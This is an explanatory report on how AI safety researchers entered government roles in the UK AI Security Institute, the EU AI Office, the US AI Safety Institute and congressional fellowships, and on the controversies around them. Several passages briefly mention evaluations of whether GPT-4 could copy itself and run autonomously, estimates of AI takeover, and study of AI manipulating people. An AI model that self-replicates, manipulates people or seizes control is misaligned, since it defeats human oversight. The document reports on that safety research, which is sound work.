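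On 23 September 2026 the government announced that Leung would give up both full-time roles at the end of the month because of her personal circumstances. She became vice-chair of UK AISI and security adviser to a new AI taskforce in the centre of government, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Much of her job had little to do with testing models by the time she gave up the full-time roles. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with helping to build the institute's research programme, but also with an AI agreement with Ukraine and zones for building data centres.

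**Geoffrey Irving** was the recruit Hogarth had most wanted. In July 2023, a candidate told Hogarth that the taskforce might attract some good people but perhaps never "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Irving left DeepMind that December, and Hogarth announced his appointment in February 2024. He started in April as a research director and later became chief scientist. In 2026, a little over two years after starting, he announced that he was leaving for the San Francisco Bay Area and his new nonprofit.

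Irving did not leave out of frustration with the civil service. In *Reflections on AISI*, he calls working at the institute his favourite job so far and thinks government friction there has in many ways fallen because good results earned the institute more freedom. He planned to stay on as an adviser and invited experienced researchers to "come and do my job". People rarely criticise an employer they are still advising, so his praise is weak evidence about morale, but he gave the same reasons for believing in the work as he had when he joined.

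Rajkumar, Irving and Leung worked full time in government for sixteen months to three years. Irving and Leung kept a formal link to the institute afterwards. None of the three used their government jobs to get better-paid ones at companies, as people often worry technical officials will, although it is too early to say where they will be in five years.

Two other senior recruits stayed for much less time. David Krueger, the Cambridge alignment researcher, left after six months. Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI, joined in October 2023. By early February, Hogarth had announced that the institute would find "other ways of collaborating" with her, which he said was partly so that she could concentrate on her other projects.

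### From "Safety" to "Security"

The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the parliamentary committee on science, Kyle (2025) explained what would change:

- The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which Kyle assigned to other teams in the department.
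- A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.
- The institute would take a leading role in testing models from any country, including "open" models that anyone can download.
- It would keep studying the possibility that AI systems themselves become dangerous, as well as the people who misuse them.

That last commitment mattered most to alignment researchers, because a government that regarded only hackers and terrorists as security risks would have had little need for people who study why a model might pursue the wrong aims. UK AISI still lists alignment and control among its research areas.

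The institute changed less than its new name suggests. In February 2024 it was already testing for chemical, biological and cyber risks, and its first advisory board included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. Chowdhury, the senior recruit most closely associated with social harms, had left a year before the renaming. Research on how AI affects people continues in a narrower form, through a "Human Influence" team that studies how AI might manipulate people or change their views.

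Kyle's letter mentions a new team but no job cuts, and the technical workforce kept growing. The renaming in February 2025 may still have affected who applied, because it gave researchers who cared mainly about discrimination less reason to join and experts in cyber attacks more reason.

Critics saw a shift towards defence. In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute objected to the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory and warned that using frontier models in national security would create security risks. Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI officer, took over as interim director that autumn. In *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, Hersey (2025) read his appointment as a further step away from safety. That reading is plausible for the leadership but less convincing for the research,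 since work on alignment and loss of control continued under Beaumont.

### Three prime ministers

Sunak, a Conservative, created the institute and lost power eight months later. Labour kept the institute, its chair and its technical leaders, though it could easily have dropped Sunak's favourite project. Under Starmer, the institute reported £66 million a year in funding, and Leung became his adviser, which gave the institute direct access to the prime minister's office.

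In autumn 2025 Ilott was promoted to a more senior AI post in the department, and Beaumont replaced him as director of UK AISI. Transformer reported that a reshuffle at about the same time replaced Kyle with Liz Kendall and made Kanishka Narayan the minister responsible for the institute. In the same few months, UK AISI also had to share its chief technology officer with the prime minister.

A bigger reorganisation followed in July 2026, when Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Starmer, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. He moved UK AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* also announced a new AI taskforce, which Leung would later advise. Ilott took charge of the taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

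The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the abolition of the department a mistake. It argued that spreading the work across three departments, each with wider responsibilities, would make coordination harder. UK AISI may have fared better than most of the department. It was close to the prime minister again, as in 2023, and its founding director was running the neighbouring taskforce. But this position also made UK AISI more dependent on the prime minister's interest in AI.

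The institute's technical staff seem to have been reasonably well protected from British politics. Their posts outlasted a change of governing party, a change of prime minister and the end of their department. Most of the people who left around these events, such as Rajkumar, had political roles or close ties to ministers.

### Leadership and hiring in autumn 2026

Several senior posts at UK AISI changed hands around the start of autumn. In August, Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and government adviser who had helped set up the institute, became its director. Beaumont returned to GCHQ, as UKTN reported in *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer. Irving had announced his departure, and Leung stepped back at the end of September. When the government promised to appoint another adviser to the prime minister, it did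 not mention a new chief technology officer.

All three of the institute's directors have been officials or advisers, not alignment researchers. Irving, Leung and the research directors have held the technical authority, so their departures matter more than the changes of director. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who became a research director in February 2024, provided some continuity, at least until mid-2026.

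In mid-October the AI Security Institute had eight job adverts open. Four were general calls for expressions of interest, including one for research directors, the level at which Irving had joined. Two were for alignment work, one to lead research on the risks of AI agents and the other for a researcher or engineer on a team that looks for misaligned behaviour. The last two were for a software engineer to work on chemical and biological risks and an engineering lead for the Human Influence team. Applications for another job, which involved attacking safeguards against misuse, had closed on 30 September.

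The list suggests that the institute still wanted alignment researchers and was short of senior people to lead them. However, an expression of interest does not prove that a post is vacant, and a growing organisation always has some adverts open.

### Did most people stay?

It is unclear how well UK AISI has retained its researchers, because it does not publish how many people leave each year. Turnover can't be worked out from headcount growth alone. A team that grew steadily from 30 people to 100 over two years would have hired 70 people if nobody left. If 30% of the average workforce left each year, about 39 people would have left and the team would have hired about 109. The team would have 100 people either way, but with that turnover it would lose far more experience and spend far more time on recruitment.

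Some people stayed and others left. Burnikell was head of safety at the original taskforce and later ran the institute's technical research teams before his latest promotion, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*. Brigit Goebelbecker, who had worked on the institute's strategy for two years, left to run the Cooperative AI Foundation from October 2026. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser on AI risk, moved to an American nonprofit, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. None of the three fits the definition of a mover especially well, and people who change jobs are more visible than those who stay.

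Stress may have contributed to departures. The Financial Times found in September 2026 that several people at UK AISI had taken leave because of mental strain, according to the Korean newspaper article *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* (이, 2026). The article links this to the anxiety and exhaustion of studying potentially serious dangers every day. Several people out of 100 or more might not be unusual for a demanding workplace, so showing that AI safety testing is especially hard on staff would require a comparison with similar organisations.

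The institute also planned for short stays, so a researcher who returns to a university after a two-year secondment has done what it asked. Secondments attract people who would never agree to a permanent civil service career, but the institute has to replace them constantly. That is manageable for testers, because it can train new ones, but someone like Irving is much harder to replace.

### The EU AI Office

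UK AISI has no regulatory powers. It can ask a company for access to a model but cannot require the company to grant it. By October 2026, Taylor was asking in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

The European Commission, by contrast, set up its AI Office in 2024 mainly to enforce the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's rules for these models began to apply in August 2025, and it set August 2026 as the start date for the Commission's enforcement powers.

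The office needs technical staff to use those powers. In its first recruitment call, in March 2024, it sought technology specialists, whom it hired as contract agents, a standard category of temporary EU employee. Basic pay for graduate contract agents started at roughly €4,000 a month, well below the bottom of UK AISI's technical scale. The gap in take-home pay is somewhat smaller, because EU staff pay a special EU tax instead of national income tax and many who move from abroad receive an extra 16%.

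EU staff rules also normally require contract agents to be citizens of a member state and to know two EU languages. American and British researchers without EU citizenship are therefore usually ineligible, which excludes much of the small field of experienced alignment researchers. UK AISI could recruit from the same international pool as the AI companies, which allowed it to hire Davies, an American.

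The EU's AI Office also appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to lead the drafting of a code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code details how companies can meet the Act's broad requirements for these models, for example by assessing severe risks before releasing a model. The experts did not have to become EU officials, and several worked outside the EU.

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher in Montreal who also advised UK AISI, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Rajkumar was one of his vice-chairs. Markus Anderljung, a governance researcher who had earlier advised the UK Cabinet Office, was a vice-chair of the group on how companies manage risk internally. The Commission published the finished code in July 2025.

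Researchers who helped draft the code could influence binding rules without taking a pay cut, passing the nationality test or moving to Brussels full-time. Rajkumar did so while finishing his PhD, according to an April 2025 conference biography. But the drafters' work ended once the text was finished, and the AI Office still needed its own specialists to judge whether companies were following it.

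## How did alignment researchers enter the US government before 2025?

The best-known route was the AI safety institute in the Commerce Department. It hired one leading alignment researcher, Paul Christiano, and at least a few younger machine learning researchers, while most of its senior posts went to lawyers, officials and policy scholars. The institute had no power to regulate, no legislation establishing it and much less money than its British counterpart. But the president had given its parent agency a list of technical tasks with deadlines, and the agency needed people to do them.

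### A mandate without a law

NIST, the parent agency, had about 3,400 employees and a long record in measurement, including decades of work on speech and face recognition. President Biden's order of October 2023 assigned it new tasks, and *AI Innovation Lab* (Tabassi, 2024) lists the deadlines. By 26 July 2024, NIST had to start an initiative on benchmarks for AI capabilities, provide test environments and publish guidelines for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Further deadlines ran into January 2025.

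Another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, was responsible for the order's main compulsory rule for AI developers. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, roughly ten times the amount behind most models then on sale, would have to report the model and their safety tests to the bureau. The institute could only ask companies to cooperate. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, said in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), a public interview that July, that the institute would also look at smaller models if their capabilities had jumped.

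Officials had created the institute by administrative decision, without a law from Congress. Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* warned that officials could therefore change its scope or abolish it in the same way. Rumman Chowdhury, who then ran the AI nonprofit Humane Intelligence, was more optimistic, telling VentureBeat in February 2024 that NIST's people were government employees rather than political appointees, so the work was "not at the whims of whoever is in power". But a year later most of the institute's staff were still on probation, according to Fortune (2025), and federal employees on probation are much easier to dismiss.

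The institute was short of money from the beginning, and Chowdhury called it an "unfunded mandate". Congress provided $10 million in March 2024, partly to hire experts in red-teaming and capability evaluation, according to *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2024). The same budget cut NIST's overall funding by more than 10% (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*, 2025). *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* (Taylor, 2024) reported that the agency had frozen hiring and reduced its number of students and postdoctoral researchers.

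A government technology fund added another $10 million in July, according to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). Kelly's interviewer put the British institute's budget at about $65 million a year. At an assumed $250,000 a year for each American specialist's salary, benefits and overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people for a year and leave nothing for computing.

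### Who ran the institute?

The first two appointments came in February 2024, when the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* named Kelly director and Elham Tabassi chief technology officer. Five more, including Christiano, followed in April. Conrad Stosz arrived that month on a temporary assignment and became permanent head of policy in August, according to MeriTalk.

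| Person | Post | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | Law graduate and White House economic adviser who helped shape the AI order |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer | NIST scientist who led its voluntary framework for managing AI risks |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | Alignment researcher |
| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | Social anthropologist who had run defence and intelligence research programmes |
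| Mara Quintero Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Lawyer and Commerce Department official |
| Rob Reich | Senior adviser | Stanford political scientist who writes on ethics and technology |
| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | White House AI policy official |
| Conrad Stosz | Head of policy | Director of AI at the White House budget office |

Christiano was the only alignment researcher among the eight. Tabassi was also a technical scientist, but she had spent her career in measurement and standards. The mix made some sense, because a new agency needs people who can get a budget approved and negotiate with other governments. But it left the institute relying heavily on Christiano for senior alignment experience.

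### Christiano's appointment

NIST (2024) published the news on 16 April. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, Christiano would design and run tests of frontier models, focusing on capabilities that mattered for national security. He would also contribute to guidance on how to conduct such tests and advise on ways to make the models safer and more secure.

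Officials liked to cite his work on learning from human feedback as his credential. Kelly brought it up twice in the CSIS interview, as proof that the government could now judge the companies' models for itself. His later work was closer to the government job. At the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which also did theoretical research, he launched a project to test companies' models from outside. That project later became the independent nonprofit METR.

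In 2023 ARC helped test whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could replicate autonomously, which roughly means copying itself and continuing to run without human help. ARC found the model "ineffective" at this, according to an April 2024 Ars Technica article reposted on NewsBlur. Few people had run such a test on an unreleased commercial model, and the institute was about to do similar work for the government.

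Christiano also recognized that drawing out a model's harmful abilities during testing could in principle cause an accident, but he judged that underestimating what models could do was a much larger risk. He wanted regulation, but he did not think companies had to stop development. He thought the risk in 2023 was low enough to justify continued development by anyone with a good plan for detecting and responding to greater danger.

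### Did NIST's staff revolt?

In March 2024, before officials announced Christiano's appointment, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over it. They allegedly objected to his links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and in which many people see AI as a possible catastrophe. They reportedly feared for the institute's objectivity. One source also alleged that managers had rushed him through the hiring process without telling anyone, and VentureBeat attributed the choice to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo.

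All of this rested on "at least two" anonymous sources "with direct knowledge of the situation". The article did not say whether they worked at NIST, how many colleagues shared their view, or who had threatened to leave. The Commerce Department does not comment on staffing. In April, Ars Technica looked for public statements from NIST employees considering resignation and found none. Some staff were probably unhappy, but the evidence is too weak to call it a "revolt", as VentureBeat's headline did.

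There is better evidence that people around NIST doubted the field Christiano came from. In December 2023, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the agency about its plans to fund AI safety research. COSSA's *Congressional Leaders Seek Clarity and Commitment in NIST AI Safety Research Funding* summarises their complaints that the field's findings were often self-referential and lacked rigorous critique, and that researchers disagreed about basic definitions. A measurement scientist could share these doubts without being hostile to Christiano.

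Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that the president's order required. But he understood why NIST's scientists might be apprehensive about testing for "hypothetical risks", and said Raimondo should reconsider the appointment if it really would drive out the agency's best people. He did not object to the speed of the appointment, which he thought the order's deadlines made necessary.

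### Christiano's probabilities of catastrophe

Much of the public criticism concerned Christiano's estimates of AI risk. On a 2023 podcast, he had put the chance of an AI takeover that killed many or most people at 10–20%, and the chance of "doom" soon after human-level AI at about 50%. SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) used "AI 'doomer'" in its headline. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* turned the second figure into a "50/50" chance of AI wiping out humanity.

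That was wrong, because Christiano's "doom" included futures in which most people survive. He had separated the possibilities in a post on the web forum LessWrong in 2023:

| Outcome | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI systems take over, whether or not people die | 22% |
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, from any cause | 20% |
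| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI, in any way | 46% |

The outcomes overlap, so the figures can't be added together. Less than half of the 46% involves an AI takeover. Much of the rest comes from Christiano's worry that AI would speed up technological change so much that people would ruin their future in some other way.

Timnit Gebru, who founded an institute for AI ethics research, objected that Christiano had made the numbers up. He had largely conceded this in the post, where he called the figures best guesses that changed from day to day and denied having a calibrated model behind them. Only one estimate, a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans would take over, was closely related to his job, and he did not recommend that readers defer even to that one.

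The linguist Emily Bender made the more serious criticism that the president's order directed NIST to worry about "fantasy scenarios" when it should have been studying what people do with technology. Her argument was about priorities, so more accurate risk estimates would not settle it. Testing whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon is useful whatever one thinks of AI takeover, but a small institute that spends money on that test has less for studying discrimination.

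NIST kept working on the subjects Bender cared about. In May 2024 it launched a separate programme, ARIA, to test AI systems' effects in their social setting. Tabassi's slides from the following month list Chowdhury as an associate on one of NIST's other AI teams. NIST housed both the work the critics preferred and Christiano's, and the two competed for some of the same attention and money.

### The less senior researchers

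Kelly spoke of recruits from MIT, Stanford and "a lot of the leading safety labs". The institute's announcements named few of them prominently, and there is little documentation of the careers that can be traced.

Benjamin Edelman is the clearer case. TechCongress' *Ben Edelman* describes a Harvard computer science PhD whose research examined how AI models learn during training and how machine learning interacts with strategic incentives. NIST created Edelman's staff page in November 2024. By December 2025, that page, *Benjamin Edelman (Fed)* (2024), listed Edelman as leading work on the security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Edelman counts as an alignment researcher who moved into government if research on the basic science of deep learning counts as technical safety research, which is debatable.

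Tony Wang had a closer connection to safety research. As an MIT doctoral student, Wang worked with the safety nonprofit FAR.AI on attacks against KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. The researchers trained opponents that beat KataGo by luring it into serious blunders, without learning to play Go well themselves. They later tested three defenses for such programs, and new attacks got past all three. This suggested that an AI system can be superhuman on average and still fail badly against someone looking for its weaknesses. FAR.AI's profile, *Tony Wang*, lists NIST as an affiliation but gives no start date, so Wang may have arrived after January 2025.

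The White House officials with the best-documented AI roles had policy backgrounds. Ben Buchanan came from a university policy centre. Kelly, Latonero and Stosz all worked at the White House before moving to the institute, so they brought NIST more experience of government than of alignment research.

### Hiring rules and pay

The main federal civil service pay scale was capped at $191,900 in 2024, almost exactly what UK AISI's best-paid specialists below its senior leaders earn. An experienced researcher leaving an AI company would have taken a similar pay cut in either country. But senior US officials in expensive cities ordinarily earned close to that amount, while Britain had needed a special allowance to reach it.

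Citizenship made a bigger difference, because a 1976 executive order limits most permanent federal jobs to US citizens and nationals. Many of the doctoral students and company researchers working on AI in the United States are foreign, so the institute could not easily hire them even when they lived near its San Francisco office. It also had little chance of recruiting Britons, although UK AISI could recruit Americans.

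Ordinary federal hiring is also slow, and it requires agencies to rank candidates formally and give preference to military veterans. In December 2023 the government's personnel agency let departments skip those steps for many AI jobs because qualified people were scarce. An unusually fast appointment in early 2024 was therefore not improper in itself. Neither VentureBeat nor the Commerce Department identified the procedure used to appoint Christiano, so the allegation that the process was rushed is hard to assess.

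Shares in AI companies could be another obstacle. Federal law generally bars employees from working on matters that affect their own investments, so a researcher with a large stake in a company might have to sell it before testing that company's models. The government could avoid some of these limits by using fellowships or borrowing staff from universities, and Reich came on public service leave from Stanford.

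### What the technical staff did

The institute published its first major guidance, a draft called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, on the July deadline. A dual-use model can both help and harm, as when one that speeds up drug discovery might also help someone design a weapon. The draft set out seven objectives and 21 practices for developers, covering both before and after release, and the institute gave the public 45 days to comment.

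Developers could ignore all of the recommended practices, but Kelly hoped that customers would give them a reason to comply. A bank choosing an AI system, for example, could ask suppliers whether they followed the practices. The draft dealt mainly with people deliberately misusing models and much less with models that pursue the wrong aims, so it drew more on Christiano's experience of evaluations than on his alignment theory. The institute also planned some research closer to that theory, on interpretability and new ways to reduce risk.

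On 29 August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says the agreements provided for access to each company's major new models before and after release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to work closely with UK AISI and suggest safety improvements to the companies. Other companies, including Google, Apple and Meta, had a looser connection through a consortium of more than 280 organisations that advised on standards. Elon Musk's xAI did not join the consortium.

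The partnership with UK AISI saved the US institute time. UK AISI had started earlier and with more staff, and had publicly released its testing software, Inspect. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The US institute had named its head of AI safety only that April, and the tests would have been much harder without British tools and the companies' consent.

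The institute also had political support by then. Groups representing Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI were lobbying Congress to fund it and make it permanent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024). Senators from both parties praised NIST's work. But Donald Trump had promised to repeal the order behind much of that work, and a bill to give the institute a legal basis had not passed when he took office in January 2025.

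## Who placed technical staff in Congress and federal agencies, and why was it criticised?

Congress got much of its AI expertise from outside nonprofits, which trained specialists, introduced them to offices and paid them while they worked there. By early 2026, the Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 people in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, and TechCongress had placed 140 in Congress. Probably few of them were alignment researchers, but these programmes were one of the few ways for technical people with no political experience to get such jobs.

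Critics objected that Horizon's first funder had ties to leading AI companies. People connected with that funder held jobs close to AI policy, but nobody has shown that its interests changed a particular decision.

### Why Congress borrowed experts

Congress had its own technology advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it set up in 1974 and closed in 1995 under a new Republican majority. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Max Moran (2026) argues for rebuilding the office and cites a count in which six large technology companies employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, which would be about 350 lobbyists. By comparison, TechCongress placed 15 fellows in 2026.

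*Techies Wanted* gives a second-hand example of what a technical adviser can do. An influential policymaker learned that fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model and can remove its safeguards, takes only a small fraction of the computing power needed to train the model. This led the policymaker to favour restricting the public release of some models. If one correct fact can change a policymaker's position, technical staff are valuable and it matters who pays them.

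Experienced researchers are often too senior for congressional internships but lack the political experience for policy posts. Remco Zwetsloot saw this problem while recruiting for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled that technical people without policy experience were risky to hire, so hiring policy people and teaching them the basics of AI was often easier. He later co-founded Horizon, which placed its first fellows in 2022.

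### From application to office

Horizon's call for its 2027 fellowship, reposted in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), sets out the process:

1. Applicants answer written questions, then go through interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. They need to know a technology well but don't need policy experience. Applications closed on 30 August 2026, and Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November.
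2. From January to March, fellows train part time and remotely while keeping their old jobs. They learn how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work in the field.
3. In April and May, fellows choose which offices to approach. Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews, and nearly all of them find a place.
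4. Most fellows start in the summer and stay for a year, with the possibility of a second term. The office directs their work and Horizon pays them.

A researcher who applied in August would start work ten months to a year later. Horizon's junior fellows follow the same steps but can only work at think tanks.

By contrast, TechCongress fellows move to Washington first, spend three weeks in January learning how Congress works, and then interview with offices in February and March, as TechCongress described after its 2026 orientation. They do not always get the work they expected. *Trading startups for statutes* (2026), a column about the programme, describes how Victoria Houed applied in 2019 hoping to work on consumer protection and ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House.

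Fellows do much the same work as other staff. TechCongress (2026) lists writing legislation, preparing hearings and building coalitions among their duties. Some work for an individual member, whose staff each cover many subjects. Others work for a committee, where staff specialise more and are more involved in writing bills, according to 80,000 Hours.

| | Horizon | TechCongress |
|---|---|---|
| Placements | Congress, agencies and think tanks | Congress only |
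| Annual pay | $130,000 for most fellows; $190,000 or more for senior ones | $73,500 early in a career; $96,720 in mid-career |
| 2026 cohort | 35 | 16 |
| Published job outcomes | Over 90% of alumni moved into full-time policy or government roles | 30 of the first 123 fellows became full-time congressional staff |

The pay figure for Horizon is for 2027 fellows. The size of its 2026 cohort, its largest so far, comes from a job notice by the Horizon Institute for Public Service. TechCongress' *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs* gives the stipends for 2026. One fellow in that cohort does not appear in the later list of placements.

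The job figures from Horizon and TechCongress are not comparable, because Horizon counts any full-time role in policy or government, including at think tanks, while TechCongress's figure of about 24% covers only people who stayed in Congress. Horizon also selects applicants who already want a policy career, so its high figure doesn't show how many would have found such work anyway. When Horizon had placed just over 50 people, Founders Pledge judged in *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, that it was too early to measure the fellowship's effect on careers with any confidence.

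Neither programme's totals separate technical researchers from other fellows. Horizon's call mentions historians, lawyers and doctors alongside engineers and data scientists. TechCongress says its past fellows include journalists and economists, and in 2026 it added places for people with experience in fields such as climate and criminal justice. Nine of the 15 fellows placed that year had AI among their subjects, often alongside privacy, energy or cybersecurity.

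The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs a much older programme, which has sent scientists to Congress since 1973. It generally requires a doctorate, or a master's degree in engineering and several years of work experience. Nearly all its fellows therefore have research training, though usually in fields other than AI.

### How the White House borrowed Ben Buchanan

Federal agencies can also borrow staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970. The person stays on the payroll of a university or nonprofit while working for the government, and a written agreement specifies who pays. An assignment can last up to two years and be extended for up to two more.

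The best-documented AI case is Ben Buchanan, who ran a project on AI and cybersecurity at CSET. He was a policy scholar rather than an alignment researcher, but his case became important to critics of donor-funded staff. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), which used records released under freedom of information law, Matheny hired Buchanan through the IPA and assigned him to help craft AI policy.

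Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month, so taxpayers ultimately covered the cost. By contrast, a nonprofit pays Horizon fellows, and their host offices get the work free.

The critics were concerned about CSET's funding. Between 2019 and 2021, it received $97 million, almost all its money, from Open Philanthropy. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the foundation's main funders. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic in early 2021, around when Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House.

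### The charge against Horizon

The dispute became prominent in October 2023, when Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for Horizon's first fellows. By the time of the article, three senators leading work on AI legislation, one Democrat and two Republicans, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing that the government license advanced AI development.

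Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called this a conflict of interest. He argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have an interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had a stake in Anthropic.

Other critics worried more about ideas than profits. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on human extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and other harms that AI already caused. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought Congress might give AI only one burst of attention. Even a donor with no financial stake could distort policy by diverting that attention from existing harms.

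The two complaints overlapped on licensing. Raji argued that only a few companies could afford to comply, which would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden those two companies and spare smaller ones. Moskovitz's side of the industry was also divided over licensing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt it, while Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it looked "like picking winners".

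Zwetsloot told Bordelon that Horizon did not pursue policy goals, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk or send fellows to particular offices. The evidence on screening is mixed. Open Philanthropy wrote in an August 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", but that it also valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policies.

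AI companies also funded other fellowships. Bordelon (December 2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that Google and Microsoft were helping to pay congressional AI staff through a science nonprofit, the AAAS. This conflict of interest is more direct than Horizon's because the companies themselves were the donors.

TechCongress has stricter funding rules. It accepts no corporate money and lets no funder provide more than 20% of its budget, according to one of its job notices. However, tax data in Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE* show that Horizon gave TechCongress $240,000 and the AAAS $150,000. Horizon's grant does not break TechCongress's ban on corporate money, but some of Horizon's donors may have indirectly supported TechCongress.

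### Ted Cruz's letters

In July 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, opened an investigation into outside funding of Biden administration staff. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* lists letters to the Commerce Department, the Transportation Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the National Science Foundation.

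Cruz questioned how agencies had carried out Biden's AI order with so few new staff. The order required more than 100 actions, and the White House said in April 2024 that agencies had met every deadline so far while hiring 150 people for AI roles. In the letter to Commerce, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz suggested that borrowed staff might have done the rest of the work, though he also mentioned other possibilities, such as giving existing employees extra duties. He demanded a list of everyone working at the department under the IPA and similar programmes, with their titles, offices and tasks.

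Much of the letter's evidence about donors came from the press, including Bordelon's article and a New York Post report that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of AI staff at three agencies. Cruz concluded that "large AI technology companies" were shaping policy from the inside. This went further than the evidence, because a philanthropist who holds shares in an AI company does not amount to the company itself. In a footnote, Cruz named Paul Christiano as an official with close ties to industry because he had worked at OpenAI, but did not allege that he had joined the government through the IPA.

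Cruz had a better case on transparency. Agencies did not have to report IPA assignments to the government's central personnel office, so Congress could not easily find out how many staff agencies had borrowed or who paid them. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, had told Bordelon that there should be "full disclosure" of where fellows came from.

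Horizon fellows who wanted to disclose every funder might not be able to. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, another foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna's, gave $11.8 million, or 39%. A further $14 million came through National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money from many individual donors. Tax filings do not identify whose money funded those grants.

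In November 2024, Cruz also asked the Justice Department to look into whether European AI policy groups were avoiding registration as foreign agents. His letter named the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to a note by the lawyer Tessa Capeloto.

Cruz did agree with the fellowships' supporters that Congress lacks expertise in AI. Founders Pledge quotes him saying that it "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on the subject.

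### Did placed staff change policy?

The Washington Examiner's April 2026 report linked Buchanan to the restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Semafor had called Buchanan one of the key architects of Biden's effort to restrict chip exports. Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the controls in 2025, but the first major rules dated from October 2022, more than two years earlier. Anthropic's later support shows that it agreed with the policy but doesn't show that it had asked for it.

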